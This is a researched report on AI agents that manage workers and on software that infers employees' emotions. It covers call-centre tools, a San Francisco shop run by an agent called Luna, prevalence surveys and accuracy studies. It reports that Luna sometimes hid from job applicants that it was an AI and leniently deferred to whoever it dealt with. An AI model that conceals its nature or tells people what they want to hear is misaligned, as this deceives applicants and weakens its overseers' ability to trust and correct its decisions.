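# AI managers and workers' emotions: what they may infer and act on

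## What does it mean for an AI agent to manage people and read their feelings?

An AI manager is software, usually built on a language model, that does work a human supervisor would otherwise do, such as drawing up rotas, answering leave requests, commenting on performance and sometimes deciding who keeps a job. Vendors claim that other programs can detect how people feel from their faces, voices, heartbeats or messages. Companies can now connect the two, and employers, vendors, unions, regulators and researchers disagree about whether they should. These groups also use words like "managing", "emotion" and "monitoring" to mean different things, so the terms need defining first.

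### From rota software to managing agents

Algorithmic management is the older and broader practice. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), an employer survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term for software that fully or partly takes over tasks traditionally done by human managers. A later summary of the survey lists fifteen such uses for instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers. None of them requires AI. A simple program that fills shifts qualifies, and by the OECD's wording, so does a tool that collects data on workers without processing it. Two of the monitoring uses concern how a worker feels or functions. One tracks the tone of conversations, calls and emails, and the other tracks fatigue or alertness.

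Most older management software does one job with fixed inputs. A scheduling program takes staff availability and expected demand and returns a rota. A scoring program takes calls per hour and returns a rank. A managing agent, meaning an AI agent that carries out tasks of a human supervisor, can converse, keep notes, choose its own steps and act. It uses a language model that receives text, such as a worker's message, the current rota and notes from last week. The model generates either a reply or a command to a tool, for instance to change Thursday's shift. The surrounding software runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model signals that the task is complete. The same system can therefore discuss a shift with a worker and change it.

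*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes systems that optimise decisions or workflows from agents that perceive context, reason through a task and act without intervention. It focuses on the narrower case of agents that imitate one particular manager. Its evidence comes from workshops in which 23 managers and workers invented future scenarios, so it is better evidence of hopes and fears than of what agents do.

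Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is an example of an AI agent managing people. Andon Labs, an AI research company, opened it in April 2026 under the direction of Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's model Claude. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists the agent's tools: the bank account, email, the messaging service Slack, a phone system, hiring and scheduling. According to the post, no human approved that week's changes to staff schedules beforehand.

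Luna's memory was a weak point. A language model retains nothing between calls except what the surrounding software saves and feeds back to it, so a document left out of that input no longer affects its decisions. Luna had written a staff handbook that called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the handbook "disappeared" from the agent's memory, and that an employee who was late to 17 of 23 shifts was treated leniently for weeks. Luna eventually decided to dismiss the employee, the first such decision by an AI that Andon Labs knows of.

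### Why supervisors watch feelings

Five managerial tasks bring an agent close to workers' feelings: scheduling, feedback, wellbeing checks, discipline and dismissal. Wellbeing checks ask about feelings directly. Feedback can encourage or humiliate. In discipline and dismissal, where income is at stake, supervisors often judge workers partly by how they take the news. Scheduling determines when people rest, though it looks the least emotional of the five, and workers do not always ask for what is good for them. One worker managed by Luna, an AI agent, wanted to work every day in May to save for a car. Luna asked a few considerate questions and agreed. Humans at Andon Labs had to reverse the decision because local law bars working seven days in a row, according to 虎嗅's Chinese article *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026; roughly, "I want AI to replace my boss, right now").

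Supervisors monitored workers' feelings long before computers claimed to. Cabin crew, nurses, shop assistants and call-centre staff have jobs that require them to show certain feelings and hide others, which the sociologist Arlie Hochschild called emotional labour. Workers can do this by surface acting, which changes only their outward expression, or by deep acting, in which they try to bring on the feeling itself. *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) brings together research that links emotional labour to lower job satisfaction, more stress and burnout. Employers expect more of it in service work and in jobs that society has treated as women's, and they tend to undervalue it there. Still, companies that rely on friendly service have a reason to check whether their staff are friendly.

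Software extends the reach of that check. A floor manager sees a worker's smile for a few minutes a day and knows that it may be an act. Mantello and Ho (2023), in *Emotional AI and the future of wellbeing in the post-pandemic workplace*, argue that workers whose emotions become transparent lose their "backstage", the place where they can drop the performance. Boyd and Andalibi similarly expect that workers would have to manage their feelings for the software as well as for the customer. They base this forecast on 86 US patent applications for emotion-recognition software with workplace uses, which are fair evidence of what inventors hope to build but poor evidence of daily practice.

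One of those applications describes a system that estimates emotions on customer calls, records which employees deal well with angry callers, and uses the record to route later calls. The employees who are best at calming customers are then sent more of the angry ones, which can wear them out even though the system punishes nobody. Health and safety specialists would class that as a psychosocial risk, meaning a feature of work, such as overload or lack of control, that can damage mental health. An employer might well buy emotion software to find such risks and end up creating one.

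### Emotion, mood, stress and tiredness

Researchers use "affect" as the general term for emotions, moods and feelings of pleasure, stress or arousal. *The field of Affective Computing* (Gratch, 2021) is an overview of research on machines that recognise and simulate such states. It separates emotions, moods and dispositions, which people don't always distinguish in everyday speech. Emotions are short, strong and about something in particular, as when one person is angry at another. Moods are weaker, last longer and have no specific trigger. Dispositions, such as being an anxious person, can persist for years.

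Stress fits none of these neatly. It is a response of body and mind to demands that strain a person's ability to cope, and it may come with fear, irritation or even excitement. Mental health is also different. Depression, in the medical sense, is a condition that a clinician diagnoses. Fatigue is largely physical, and a tired driver may be cheerful.

Much of the debate does not separate these states. Mantello and Ho list stress, anxiety and depression alongside anger as "negative emotions". One patent in Boyd and Andalibi's collection groups employees' tiredness with stress, anger and disrespect. Moore and Barnard (2025), in *Affective computing, algorithmic affect management, and the quantified worker*, call the habit of linking fatigue to emotion potentially problematic. In practice, each state calls for a different response. A drowsy lorry driver should stop driving, whatever his mood.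 A team under stress may need less work. A depressed worker may need confidential help and probably does not want the rota software to have that information, while an angry worker may have a legitimate complaint. An agent that receives a single "negative" score cannot tell these people apart.

Showing a feeling is also different from having it. Gratch describes emotion as several components: an appraisal of events, bodily changes, expression in face and voice, an urge to act, the experience itself, and the effort to control it. Researchers increasingly agree that these components are only loosely linked. People smile out of politeness, surprise or frustration as well as happiness. Amazon marketed its image-analysis software Rekognition as able to detect emotions such as happy or sad, but Gratch found a narrower claim deep in the documentation, that it detects emotions that *appear* to be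 on the face. The software predicts what an onlooker would think a face expresses.

An emotion inference is a system's conclusion about what a person feels, drawn from signals such as face, voice, body, text or behaviour. Self-report is what workers themselves say they feel, which can be unreliable at work because people have good reasons to tell the boss that everything is fine.

Loose vocabulary affects policy. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI, urged regulators to ban affect recognition in important decisions about people's lives and opportunities. Gratch objects that the institute condemned a whole field on evidence about one narrow practice, guessing basic emotions from pictures of faces without context. This objection weakens the argument for a ban based on inaccuracy, but better evidence on accuracy cannot settle Boyd and Andalibi's question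 of what these systems would do to a workplace even if their inferences were accurate and unbiased.

### Sensing, inferring, storing, acting

Boyd and Andalibi sorted what each patent application proposed into input, output and action. Counting storage separately gives four steps, which arguments about emotion software often treat as one. For example, a call-centre worker's headset microphone picks up her voice (sensing), and a program uses her pitch, pace and volume to produce an estimate, such as "high stress" (inferring). The estimate goes into her file (storing), and three months later a managing agent consults the file when deciding whether to renew her contract (acting). Someone might accept the microphone, since the company records calls anyway, but object to everything after it. Someone else might accept the estimate if it were deleted at the end of the call.

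The steps do not always occur together. A lorry cab that sounds an alarm when the driver's eyelids droop has to sense, infer and act, but it can discard the data a second later. An employer can also store years of recorded calls and infer nothing from them until a vendor supplies software that can.

Roughly 40 of the 86 patent applications use text, 37 use speech and 25 use images of faces, and most combine several sources. Only six use people's own reports of how they feel. European Union rules on emotion inference depend on whether the data is biometric, meaning that it comes from a person's body or behaviour, as faces, voices, heart rates and typing rhythms do. The wording of an email and the sound of a voice may therefore come under different rules. The proposed actions also vary widely. Some systems would send "cheer up" messages or wake a sleepy driver, while others would inform decisions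 to hire, fire or call the police.

Storing inferences about workers' feelings lets employers use them later for other purposes. The system in the patent that groups tiredness with anger would keep both on a server, where an employer could use them for "laying-off underperforming employees". Function creep occurs when an organisation collects data for one purpose, such as wellbeing, and uses it for another, such as discipline. Mantello and Ho fear this could happen with health wristbands that analyse the wearer's tone of voice, whose readings could end up being used alongside data from the scanners that track warehouse workers' productivity.

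*Data on our minds* (2024), a report from the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, uses the term "algorithmic affect management" for technologies that connect inferences about emotions and behaviour at work to algorithmic management. Trust for London's summary of the report, also titled *Data on our minds*, ties the term to biometric data. That narrower definition would exclude an agent that reads only emails and chat messages, the material language models handle best.

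### Explicit scores and incidental reading

So far the inference has come from a program built to detect feelings, which returns a label or a number. A language model can respond to how someone feels without such a program. One of Luna's staff wrote that he would be half an hour late and then went silent, and the shop opened an hour and a half late. 虎嗅 reports that the agent replied, roughly, "Don't worry, stay safe." A model generates its reply from the whole wording of a message, so panic, apology or sarcasm in the message changes the reply. This is incidental inference, and it happens whenever a language model answers someone.

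Explicit and incidental inference need different rules. An employer can switch off an explicit score, audit it or show it to the worker. Nobody can switch off incidental inference without losing the system's ability to understand language, and few people would want to, because an agent that treated "I can't do this any more" as a routine request would be useless, perhaps dangerous. But incidental inference can still do harm, since a message that sounds distressed may make an agent more likely to grant the sender leave, or to pass them over for a demanding shift, and no record will show why. Incidental inference becomes explicit when the agent writes "seems low this week" in its notes, because the software feeds those notes back to the model next time.

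Unrecorded influence of this kind makes human review harder. In human review, a person with the authority and information to change an automated decision examines it. A reviewer can challenge a recorded stress score but not an influence that left no record. Even with a good record, it can be hard to tell what part the reviewer played. Before Luna decided on the dismissal, people at Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the employee was a good fit. They also told it that formal warnings had already taken place, 虎嗅 reports. Luna then recommended delivering the news in a conversation, which left the task to a human, as Pirate Wires (2026) noted. The only people in a position to check the decision had helped to produce it. At the launch, Andon Labs, the legal employer of the shop's staff, promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment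 alone", but qualified this with "For now", according to Fortune (2026).

### The question and three answers

What may a managing agent conclude about a worker's emotional state, and what may it do with the conclusion? People who have thought about it tend to give one of three answers:

- Forbid it: software that manages people should not infer their emotions, or at the very least should never use such inferences in decisions about their jobs.
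- Allow it under conditions, such as a genuine safety purpose, consultation with workers, limits on storage and human review.
- Leave it to employer and worker, who can agree on what the software reads as they agree on pay and hours.

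## Where do such systems already operate?

Most of the software that already manages people has much less power than Luna. Some prompts workers during calls, and some shows managers a score. A few employers have let software start a dismissal. Only experiments like Andon Labs' let an agent hire staff and supervise them day to day. Most tools that claim to read feelings are among the less powerful, and the software with the most authority over workers does not appear to score emotions at all.

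### Tools that prompt and score

Call centres were early customers for emotion software because they already recorded conversations. In 2019, the journalist Kevin Roose described in The New York Times how the American insurer MetLife used a program from Cogito in its call centres. The program analyses how people on the call speak, including how fast and with how much energy. It then shows the worker small icons, such as a speedometer for talking too fast, a coffee cup for sounding sleepy, or a heart when the moment seems to call for empathy. Supervisors can see a tally of these prompts on a dashboard, so the program monitors workers as well as coaching them. MetLife told Roose that 1,500 of its staff used the program and that customer satisfaction had risen by 13%. However, MetLife was assessing its own purchase, and higher customer satisfaction doesn't show that the program can tell when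 someone is sleepy.

Burger King's Patty is a voice assistant in restaurant staff's headsets that can answer questions about preparing food. Thibault Roux, the company's chief digital officer, told The Verge in February 2026 that Burger King had trained the system to recognise phrases such as "please" and "thank you". Managers can then ask how their restaurant is doing on friendliness. Roux called it a coaching tool and said the company was also working on capturing tone. For now the friendliness rating measures whether staff say the expected phrases, so a miserable worker who thanks every customer would raise it. If Burger King adds tone, Patty will come much closer to inferring emotion, and different legal rules may apply.

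Other products analyse what colleagues write to each other. Aware, an American company, sells software that does this for messages on Slack, Microsoft Teams and similar services, and CNBC reported in 2024 that its customers included Walmart, Delta and Starbucks. An employer can use it to see how groups of staff react to a new policy. Jeff Schumann, then Aware's chief executive, told CNBC that the sentiment tool does not name individuals, but that a separate tool can do so for extreme threats or other risks that the client has defined. Even by the vendor's own account, workers' anonymity depends on the employer's settings. Read AI, which sells an assistant for video calls, advertises ratings of participants' engagement and sentiment. People who attended the meeting, often including the boss, can see these ratings.

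Fatigue tools tend to have the clearest purpose. SmartCap, a headband for drivers and mine workers, measures the brain's electrical activity and estimates how close the wearer is to falling asleep. Seeing Machines sells a camera system for lorry cabs that tracks the driver's eyelids and head. When the driver appears to nod off, the system sounds an alarm and shakes the seat, and staff at a monitoring centre can check the footage and contact the haulage firm. The driver gets the warning first, when it is most useful.

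The South China Morning Post reported in 2018 that some Chinese companies had put brain sensors in workers' caps to detect depression, anxiety and rage, and that managers used the readings to adjust breaks and workflow. One electricity company credited the caps with a large rise in profits. Neuroscientists doubted at the time that sensors resting on the skin could detect emotions so specifically. Moodbeam, a British wristband, avoids this problem by relying on self-report. The wearer presses a yellow button when happy and a blue one when unhappy, and the employer sees the results on a dashboard. However, workers who suspect that their boss can identify their answers have a good reason to press yellow even when they are unhappy.

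Some vendors sell software that monitors managers. The Guardian reported in 2020 that NexLP, a Chicago company, sold a program that searched emails and chat for signs of bullying and sexual harassment and alerted a lawyer or someone in human resources. Unions might find this use easier to accept than most others, since it scrutinizes the more powerful person. But to judge how a manager writes to staff, the software has to read the conversation, including what the staff write back.

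### Software that starts or shapes a dismissal

Amazon gave software more power than any of these products have, and the software did not need to infer emotions. The company used a computer system to track warehouse staff and automatically fire hundreds of them for missing productivity quotas, according to documents that The Verge obtained and Tangermann describes in *Amazon Used An AI to Automatically Fire Low-Productivity Workers*. The system did not make every decision, but its main input was how much people got done, so a worker who slowed down out of grief or exhaustion would have looked the same as one who had stopped trying. Opponents of emotion inference sometimes overlook this drawback of ignoring emotions. The usual remedy is for a supervisor to ask what is wrong, but Amazon's system had reduced the supervisor's role.

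Managers can also ask an ordinary chatbot for advice on dismissals. Resume Builder, a company that helps people write CVs, surveyed 1,342 American managers in 2025. About six in ten said they relied on AI for decisions about their direct reports, and more than one in five said they often let it make the final decision. It was a commercial online poll, so the numbers are rough. Writing in Fortune about managers who ask AI whether to fire someone, Gilman (2025) urged companies to consider the unexpected ways people might use the technology to guide their decisions. For example, a manager without any emotion software could paste an employee's recent emails into a chatbot and ask whether she seems committed to the job. The chatbot would probably give an opinion, which might not be recorded in her file.

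### Andon Market

Andon Labs went further at its shop in San Francisco, where an AI agent called Luna managed the staff. The case is good evidence about what happens when an agent manages people, but it is not evidence of emotion scoring, because no account of the shop describes a program that rated or labelled how the staff felt. Luna's responses to their moods, such as its kind reply to a late worker, were the incidental kind that any language model produces.

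The company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna picked the stock, set the opening hours and advertised jobs on the recruitment site Indeed. It interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. It did not always disclose that it was an AI unless applicants asked, so some may not have known. Luna explained that mentioning this in the advert "would confuse candidates" and probably deter good ones.

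Once the shop was open, Luna supervised mainly by message and phone. It also received still images from the security cameras, and after one showed an employee using a phone, it tightened the shop's rule on phone use. An entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, treats Luna's surveillance of staff as a harm to their rights. Software wrote the entry, and the OECD does not present it as its own view. The phone episode shows how little information an agent needs to discipline someone. Luna could act on what the employee was doing in the image without concluding anything about boredom or motivation.

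In most other respects Luna was a lenient manager, and so was Mona, the agent that Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired a barista without human help, from the advert to the job offer, Fortune reported. The two agents approved all 26 leave requests they received and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's coverage of the experiments. Their staff did not always treat them as authorities. Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and the baristas eventually set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for its stranger purchases, in view of the customers, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

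That leniency led to the dismissal. According to TechFeed, Luna had written the attendance rules six days before it hired the employee, then lost track of them. It formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals and said nothing about the other 11. On one shift, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. The employee had also bought personal snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

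After Andon Labs referred it back to the handbook, Luna at first proposed only a verbal caution. It reviewed the whole history and recommended dismissal only after a researcher mentioned the earlier formal conversations, including a written warning. Luna cited the lateness, the spending, the ignored instructions and general unreliability, and offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, chose dismissal and carried it out. Most headlines described the AI as firing someone, but Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026) more accurately described a recommendation.

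Accounts disagree about whether Luna itself had warned the employee beforehand. The Next Web reports that it had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which draws partly on Time magazine, gives a similar account. The Star, which quotes Andon Labs' post of 14 August, reports that Luna routinely forgave the lateness. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that an Andon Labs employee told the agent there had been earlier warnings.

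The figures that TechFeed takes from Andon Labs fit The Star's version better. Luna ignored 11 of 17 late arrivals, which is hardly step-by-step escalation, and a manager that had issued a written warning should not need someone else to mention it. Neither point is conclusive, because Luna had lost its handbook and could have lost a warning too, and the count of 27 unpunished late arrivals may predate any warnings. People at Andon Labs may also have held the formal conversations, or told Luna to hold them. The difference matters a good deal to the employee, because someone whose boss replies kindly to each late arrival has reason to think lateness is acceptable and may not expect to be dismissed.

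The case also undercuts Andon Labs' description of its oversight. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson has said the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, and he did not think this was one. But staff stepped in before there was any decision to check, because Luna was not making one. Thirteen days after the shop opened, a post in Luna's name on Andon Market's site answered "technically yes" when asked whether it could fire people, and promised to work with them first. Four months later, Luna needed people to raise the matter, supply the missing facts and deliver the news.

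Andon Labs then replayed the scenario three times with each of seven models to see whether other models would have acted differently. Four recommended dismissal every time, GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and the more capable models recommended it more consistently. In an extra test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a reputation for flattering its users, chose dismissal in only 20% of runs. Three runs per model is a small sample, and in the original exchange a human had asked whether the employee was really the right fit, which came close to suggesting the answer. Even so, an employer that switches to a newer model might get a stricter manager without changing its own policies. Reports disagree on which version of Claude was managing the shop. The Star names Opus 4.8 and The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6, and Andon Labs may have changed models along the way.

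Petersson said, in remarks quoted by The Next Web, that a human boss would probably have fired this employee much sooner, so the experiment did not show that the AI was ruthless. But he expects later models to be harsher, because developers increasingly train them to pursue goals. In a report by the business magazine Inc. that The Star republished, he warned that this might be "a future humans don't want to live in".

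Luna was more lenient still when it looked for a replacement. One applicant's record raised several concerns, including frequent job changes, which Luna interpreted as broad experience. The agent recommended hiring the applicant in all 21 replays, with every model. When Andon Labs reminded the models of what the dismissed employee had done, they decided to check references first in 18 of the 21 runs. The real Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs then required at least one successful reference check, and the applicant did not get the job. The agent was cautious when a human had just described a risk, and otherwise tended to agree with whoever it was dealing with. That tendency may help a worker who wants a day off, but not the person who has to cover the shift.

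Luna's employees reacted very differently. One part-time employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried about the shop's failure to make money than about the dismissal. Ynet reports that employees called working under an AI boss "nauseating" and "disgusting". With so few staff, either view could reflect one person's temperament. Ynet also reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 and that Petersson blamed Luna's leniency and poor business sense. Some of that fall must be the cost of fitting out and stocking a new shop.

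The outcome at Andon Market looks safer than it would be in a normal workplace. Andon Labs employs the staff itself, guarantees their pay and is in the business of finding out how agents fail, so it had people reading the logs. The Next Web doubts that this arrangement would last under an ordinary employer. That seems right, because a chain that bought an agent to save on managers would have fewer of them left to notice a lost handbook.

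### How common is any of this?

Surveys provide much better counts of software that manages people than of software that reads their feelings. In the October 2026 Flash Eurobarometer, a quick poll for the European Commission, 42% of the small and mid-sized EU firms surveyed said they use AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring. Firms using either technology count toward the 42%, so it is an upper limit for each.

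Workers report lower figures. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and Wright, 2025) describes a study for the European Commission that surveyed more than 70,000 workers across all EU countries in 2024 and 2025. About a quarter of EU workers are subject to algorithmic management, according to Digital Watch's summary of the findings, *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Employers track the working hours of 37% and the entry and exit times of 36%. These measurements are close to a punch clock's, and employers can infer little about mood from them.

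The EU agency Eurofound asks workers the narrower question of whether a computer program carries out a given management task. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) counts those who say it does so to a large extent or to some extent. Workers who do not know that software drew up their rota will answer no, so the method probably misses some less visible uses.

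Higher figures usually come from unusual groups or broad definitions. CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026) reports that, in a survey by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority, 75% of workers were under constant time tracking and two thirds had their communications monitored. The survey covered platform workers, whose jobs run through an app, so its figures are not a good guide to European employees in general. The OECD's employer survey found that about 90% of US firms used at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating staff, against an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The OECD included software without AI, which probably explains much of the gap between 90% and the Eurobarometer's 42%.

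None of these figures shows how many workers have software inferring their emotions, and nobody has produced a reliable count. The OECD's question about tools that track the tone of conversations, calls and emails comes closest, but an employer could truthfully answer yes if its software only flags swear words. Customer lists are not reliable either, since a company on Aware's list may have bought the software to search old messages for a lawsuit and never opened the sentiment page. Asking workers would not give a reliable count, because many of them would not know that the page exists.

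## How does software infer a feeling, and how often is it right?

Most systems, like Amazon's Rekognition, predict only how other people would label a face, voice or message, so their results depend heavily on who those people are. One face detector's results matched labels from a paid crowd about 87% of the time, but matched the filmed office workers' own diaries only 35% of the time.

### From signal to label

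Developers build most of these systems by recording a signal, reducing it to a set of features, collecting examples that people have labelled, and adjusting a model until its output matches the labels.

Face software finds a face in a video or photo, follows it, and tracks the movement of landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. It then matches the pattern to a label, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020, *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*). The tracking works fairly well. Psychologists use the Facial Action Coding System to record each visible muscle action by number (4 is a lowered brow, 12 a raised corner of the lip), without inferring what the person feels. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the review at the centre of the scientific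 dispute, reports that software agrees with expert coders on these actions more than 90% of the time when the face is well lit and turned to the camera, but less than 83% of the time on less controlled pictures.

Software learns to link a lowered brow to anger from faces that people have labeled. Expert coders are scarce, so developers often pay crowds of ordinary people to choose an emotion for each face. The raters disagree, and some developers keep that disagreement in the data. Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, used a detector of this kind, in which a face can count as 75% fear and 25% anger. An output of 0.75 for fear means roughly that three in four raters would call the face fearful, but a manager could easily read it as a 75% chance that the person is afraid.

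Voice software cuts a recording into short clips. Some programs compute pitch, pace and volume. Newer ones use a neural network that has already learned general patterns from unlabelled speech, and developers then train its last layers on emotion labels. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained a model this way on more than 150,000 podcast clips rated by outside listeners. The model scores each clip on two scales rather than naming an emotion: activation, from calm to excited, and valence, from negative to positive. Tone of voice mostly conveys activation, while the words mostly convey valence.

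Wristbands and other wearables record pulse, sweat or skin temperature, and Mantello and Ho also list breathing and gait among the signals that workplace tools collect. The emotion labels for these recordings come either from what wearers said they felt or from what experimenters did to them, on the assumption, for example, that an electric shock causes fear. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure or combination of measures that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. When people are angry, the electrical conductance of their skin can rise, fall or stay the same, and it rises in other emotions too. A wristband may therefore detect physical arousal without showing what caused it, which could be an emotion or climbing the stairs.

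The simplest programs for analyzing text count phrases, as Burger King's headset does. A language model can pick an emotion label for a message if given a list of emotions. It will also give a stress score out of ten if asked, but an 8 has no fixed meaning unless someone has compared such scores with the writers' own reports.

Typing and clicking are less direct evidence of feeling than any of these. The software that Kaur and colleagues used counted keystrokes, mouse movements, and open windows and tabs, and estimated how far the worker sat from the screen. One participant could reconstruct the previous day's to-do list from the activity record. Inferring emotion from that activity required a rule, which the researchers supplied. They assumed that a worker who was typing a lot and leaning in was absorbed, and in those cases they counted a negative or neutral face as positive.

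### Whose answer counts as right

To measure accuracy, testers need a right answer to compare the software's with, and no instrument can provide one. Barrett and colleagues point out that what researchers call accuracy is agreement between people, who may be the person concerned, the scientist or onlookers. The figure therefore depends on whose judgments the researchers use.

The correct answer in a test of emotion-recognition software is clearest when actors were told which emotion to show. Dupré and colleagues ran 937 short videos through eight commercial face classifiers. In half of the videos, people posed an emotion on request, and in the other half, students reacted spontaneously to film and television clips. The classifiers chose the expected label for 48% to 62% of the videos, compared with 72% for a panel of 14 human observers. Most classifiers did worse on the spontaneous faces.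 The products date from 2020, and current ones may do better. But better software can't make the labels for the spontaneous videos more reliable, because the people who compiled those videos decided for themselves which emotion each one showed.

Dupré and colleagues also describe an earlier test in which a program recognised 89% of intense, stereotyped expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. Human observers recognised 88% and 79%, respectively. People at work rarely show emotion as intensely as actors do, so the results for subtle expressions are the relevant ones for an employer. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* attributes the program's drop in accuracy to design, because developers have historically aimed for high accuracy on the intense expressions of carefully instructed actors. *Human and machine validation of 14 databases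 of dynamic facial expressions* reports recognition rates from 34% to 83%, depending on the collection of test videos.

Outside raters are the most common source of answers, and they are the right source when an employer wants to know whether a shop assistant looks friendly to customers. Only self-report comes close to showing whether the assistant is near a breakdown.

El-Tawil and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They trained models on outside listeners' ratings and then compared the output both with other outside ratings and with the speakers' own. Their yardstick, the concordance correlation coefficient, is 1 when two sets of ratings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. For ratings x and y it is

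CCC = 2·cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

The last term lowers the result when one set is consistently higher than the other, so a model that ranks people correctly but rates everyone as gloomier than they are will score lower.

| Recordings | What the model estimated | Match with outside raters | Match with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscripted monologues | Activation, from the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
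| Unscripted monologues | Valence, from the voice | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Unscripted monologues | Valence, from the words | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Acted conversations | Activation, from the voice | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Acted conversations | Valence, from the voice | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The models could tell moderately well whether a person sounded agitated, but in unscripted speech those judgments were almost no guide to whether the person felt agitated. The models matched speakers' own ratings much better in acted conversations, probably because those speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings and so judged their performance as an observer would. The monologues are harder to compare because outside raters judged short segments, while speakers rated the whole monologue. But averaging the models' estimates over the whole monologue still left a poor match with how agitated speakers said they felt.

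Human listeners did no better. Agreement between their ratings of the monologues and the speakers' own ratings was −0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence, so a model that copied these listeners perfectly would still predict the speakers' ratings poorly.

El-Tawil and colleagues also found an exception. They had a language model score how much each passage mattered personally to the speaker. On the top-scoring passages, a language model's valence estimates matched the speakers' own at 0.7 to 0.8, while on the least personal passages the models' match fell to near zero for the monologues. This result needs some caution, because the model that scored the passages also achieved the best match, and it may have picked passages that were easy for it to rate. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people usually make their feelings plain when they talk about something that matters to them. Most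 talk at work is about stock, deadlines and refunds, and this kind of talk gives a detector the least evidence.

### The dispute over faces

Barrett and colleagues examined what they call the common view, that each basic emotion has its own facial configuration from which others can diagnose the feeling. For this view to be true, people would have to make the face when they feel the emotion (reliability), seldom make it otherwise (specificity), and do both across situations and cultures (generalisability).

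Their main evidence on reliability is a statistical summary of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the predicted face appeared in about 22% of the episodes in which people felt the emotion, and the correlation between the face and the measured feeling was 0.31, which means the two share just under 10% of their variation. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), who produced that summary, later looked separately at studies that had coded full expressions and found an average effect of only 0.13.

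There is less evidence on specificity, because most studies never reported how often a facial expression appears without the emotion it is supposed to signal. The existing examples are discouraging. In one study of judo champions, only 8 of 55 winners gave the broad, eye-wrinkling smile that supposedly marks real happiness, and all eight were interacting with somebody at the time. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* describes research by Barrett and others in which professional actors portrayed the same emotion with many different faces, and used similar faces for different emotions.

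Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial configurations such as scowls are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring someone's emotional state from them. In their view, faces do carry meaning, but it depends on the situation. A person who scowls may be angry, concentrating or reacting to a bad joke.

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) makes a good case for the opposite conclusion, using Durán and Fernández-Dols's own analysis. It argues that the association between emotions and these signals is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and that it would be larger if the analysis had included more studies, such as those that compare people with themselves at different moments. The two sides disagree less about the data than about what counts as a strong association. An association of this size is good evidence that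 feelings and facial expressions are connected, but it is much too weak to show what a particular employee feels at a given moment, which is what a workplace emotion detector has to do.

Others argue that the older research looked at too little of the person. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and say researchers should study face, gaze, voice, head, body and touch together as they unfold. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* makes a similar case for studying genuine expressions of the whole body in motion.

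The strongest data on this side come from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024). Cowen has a commercial interest because he works for Hume AI, which sells emotion-reading software, but the study is far larger than its predecessors. The researchers collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos and asked them what they felt. Averaged over everyone who watched a video, facial reactions predicted the average reported feeling well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. A single person's reaction predicted it poorly, at 0.26 and 0.14. Reactions to the same video varied so much from person to person that no method could have got above about 0.38 from one American recording. The researchers had also told participants to use their faces expressively, an instruction office workers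 generally don't get.

Cowen and colleagues' result is useful to a film studio that wants to know how audiences respond to a trailer. It might also help an employer who wants to know, in aggregate, whether a new shift pattern is making a department miserable. For a managing agent deciding how to treat one worker, the low figures apply, and even they measure how well one face predicts the average viewer's feelings rather than the feelings of the person whose face it is.

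Both camps agree that context helps. The practical question is whether software can get enough of it, which researchers have tried to do in one workplace study.

### Fifteen workers and their diaries

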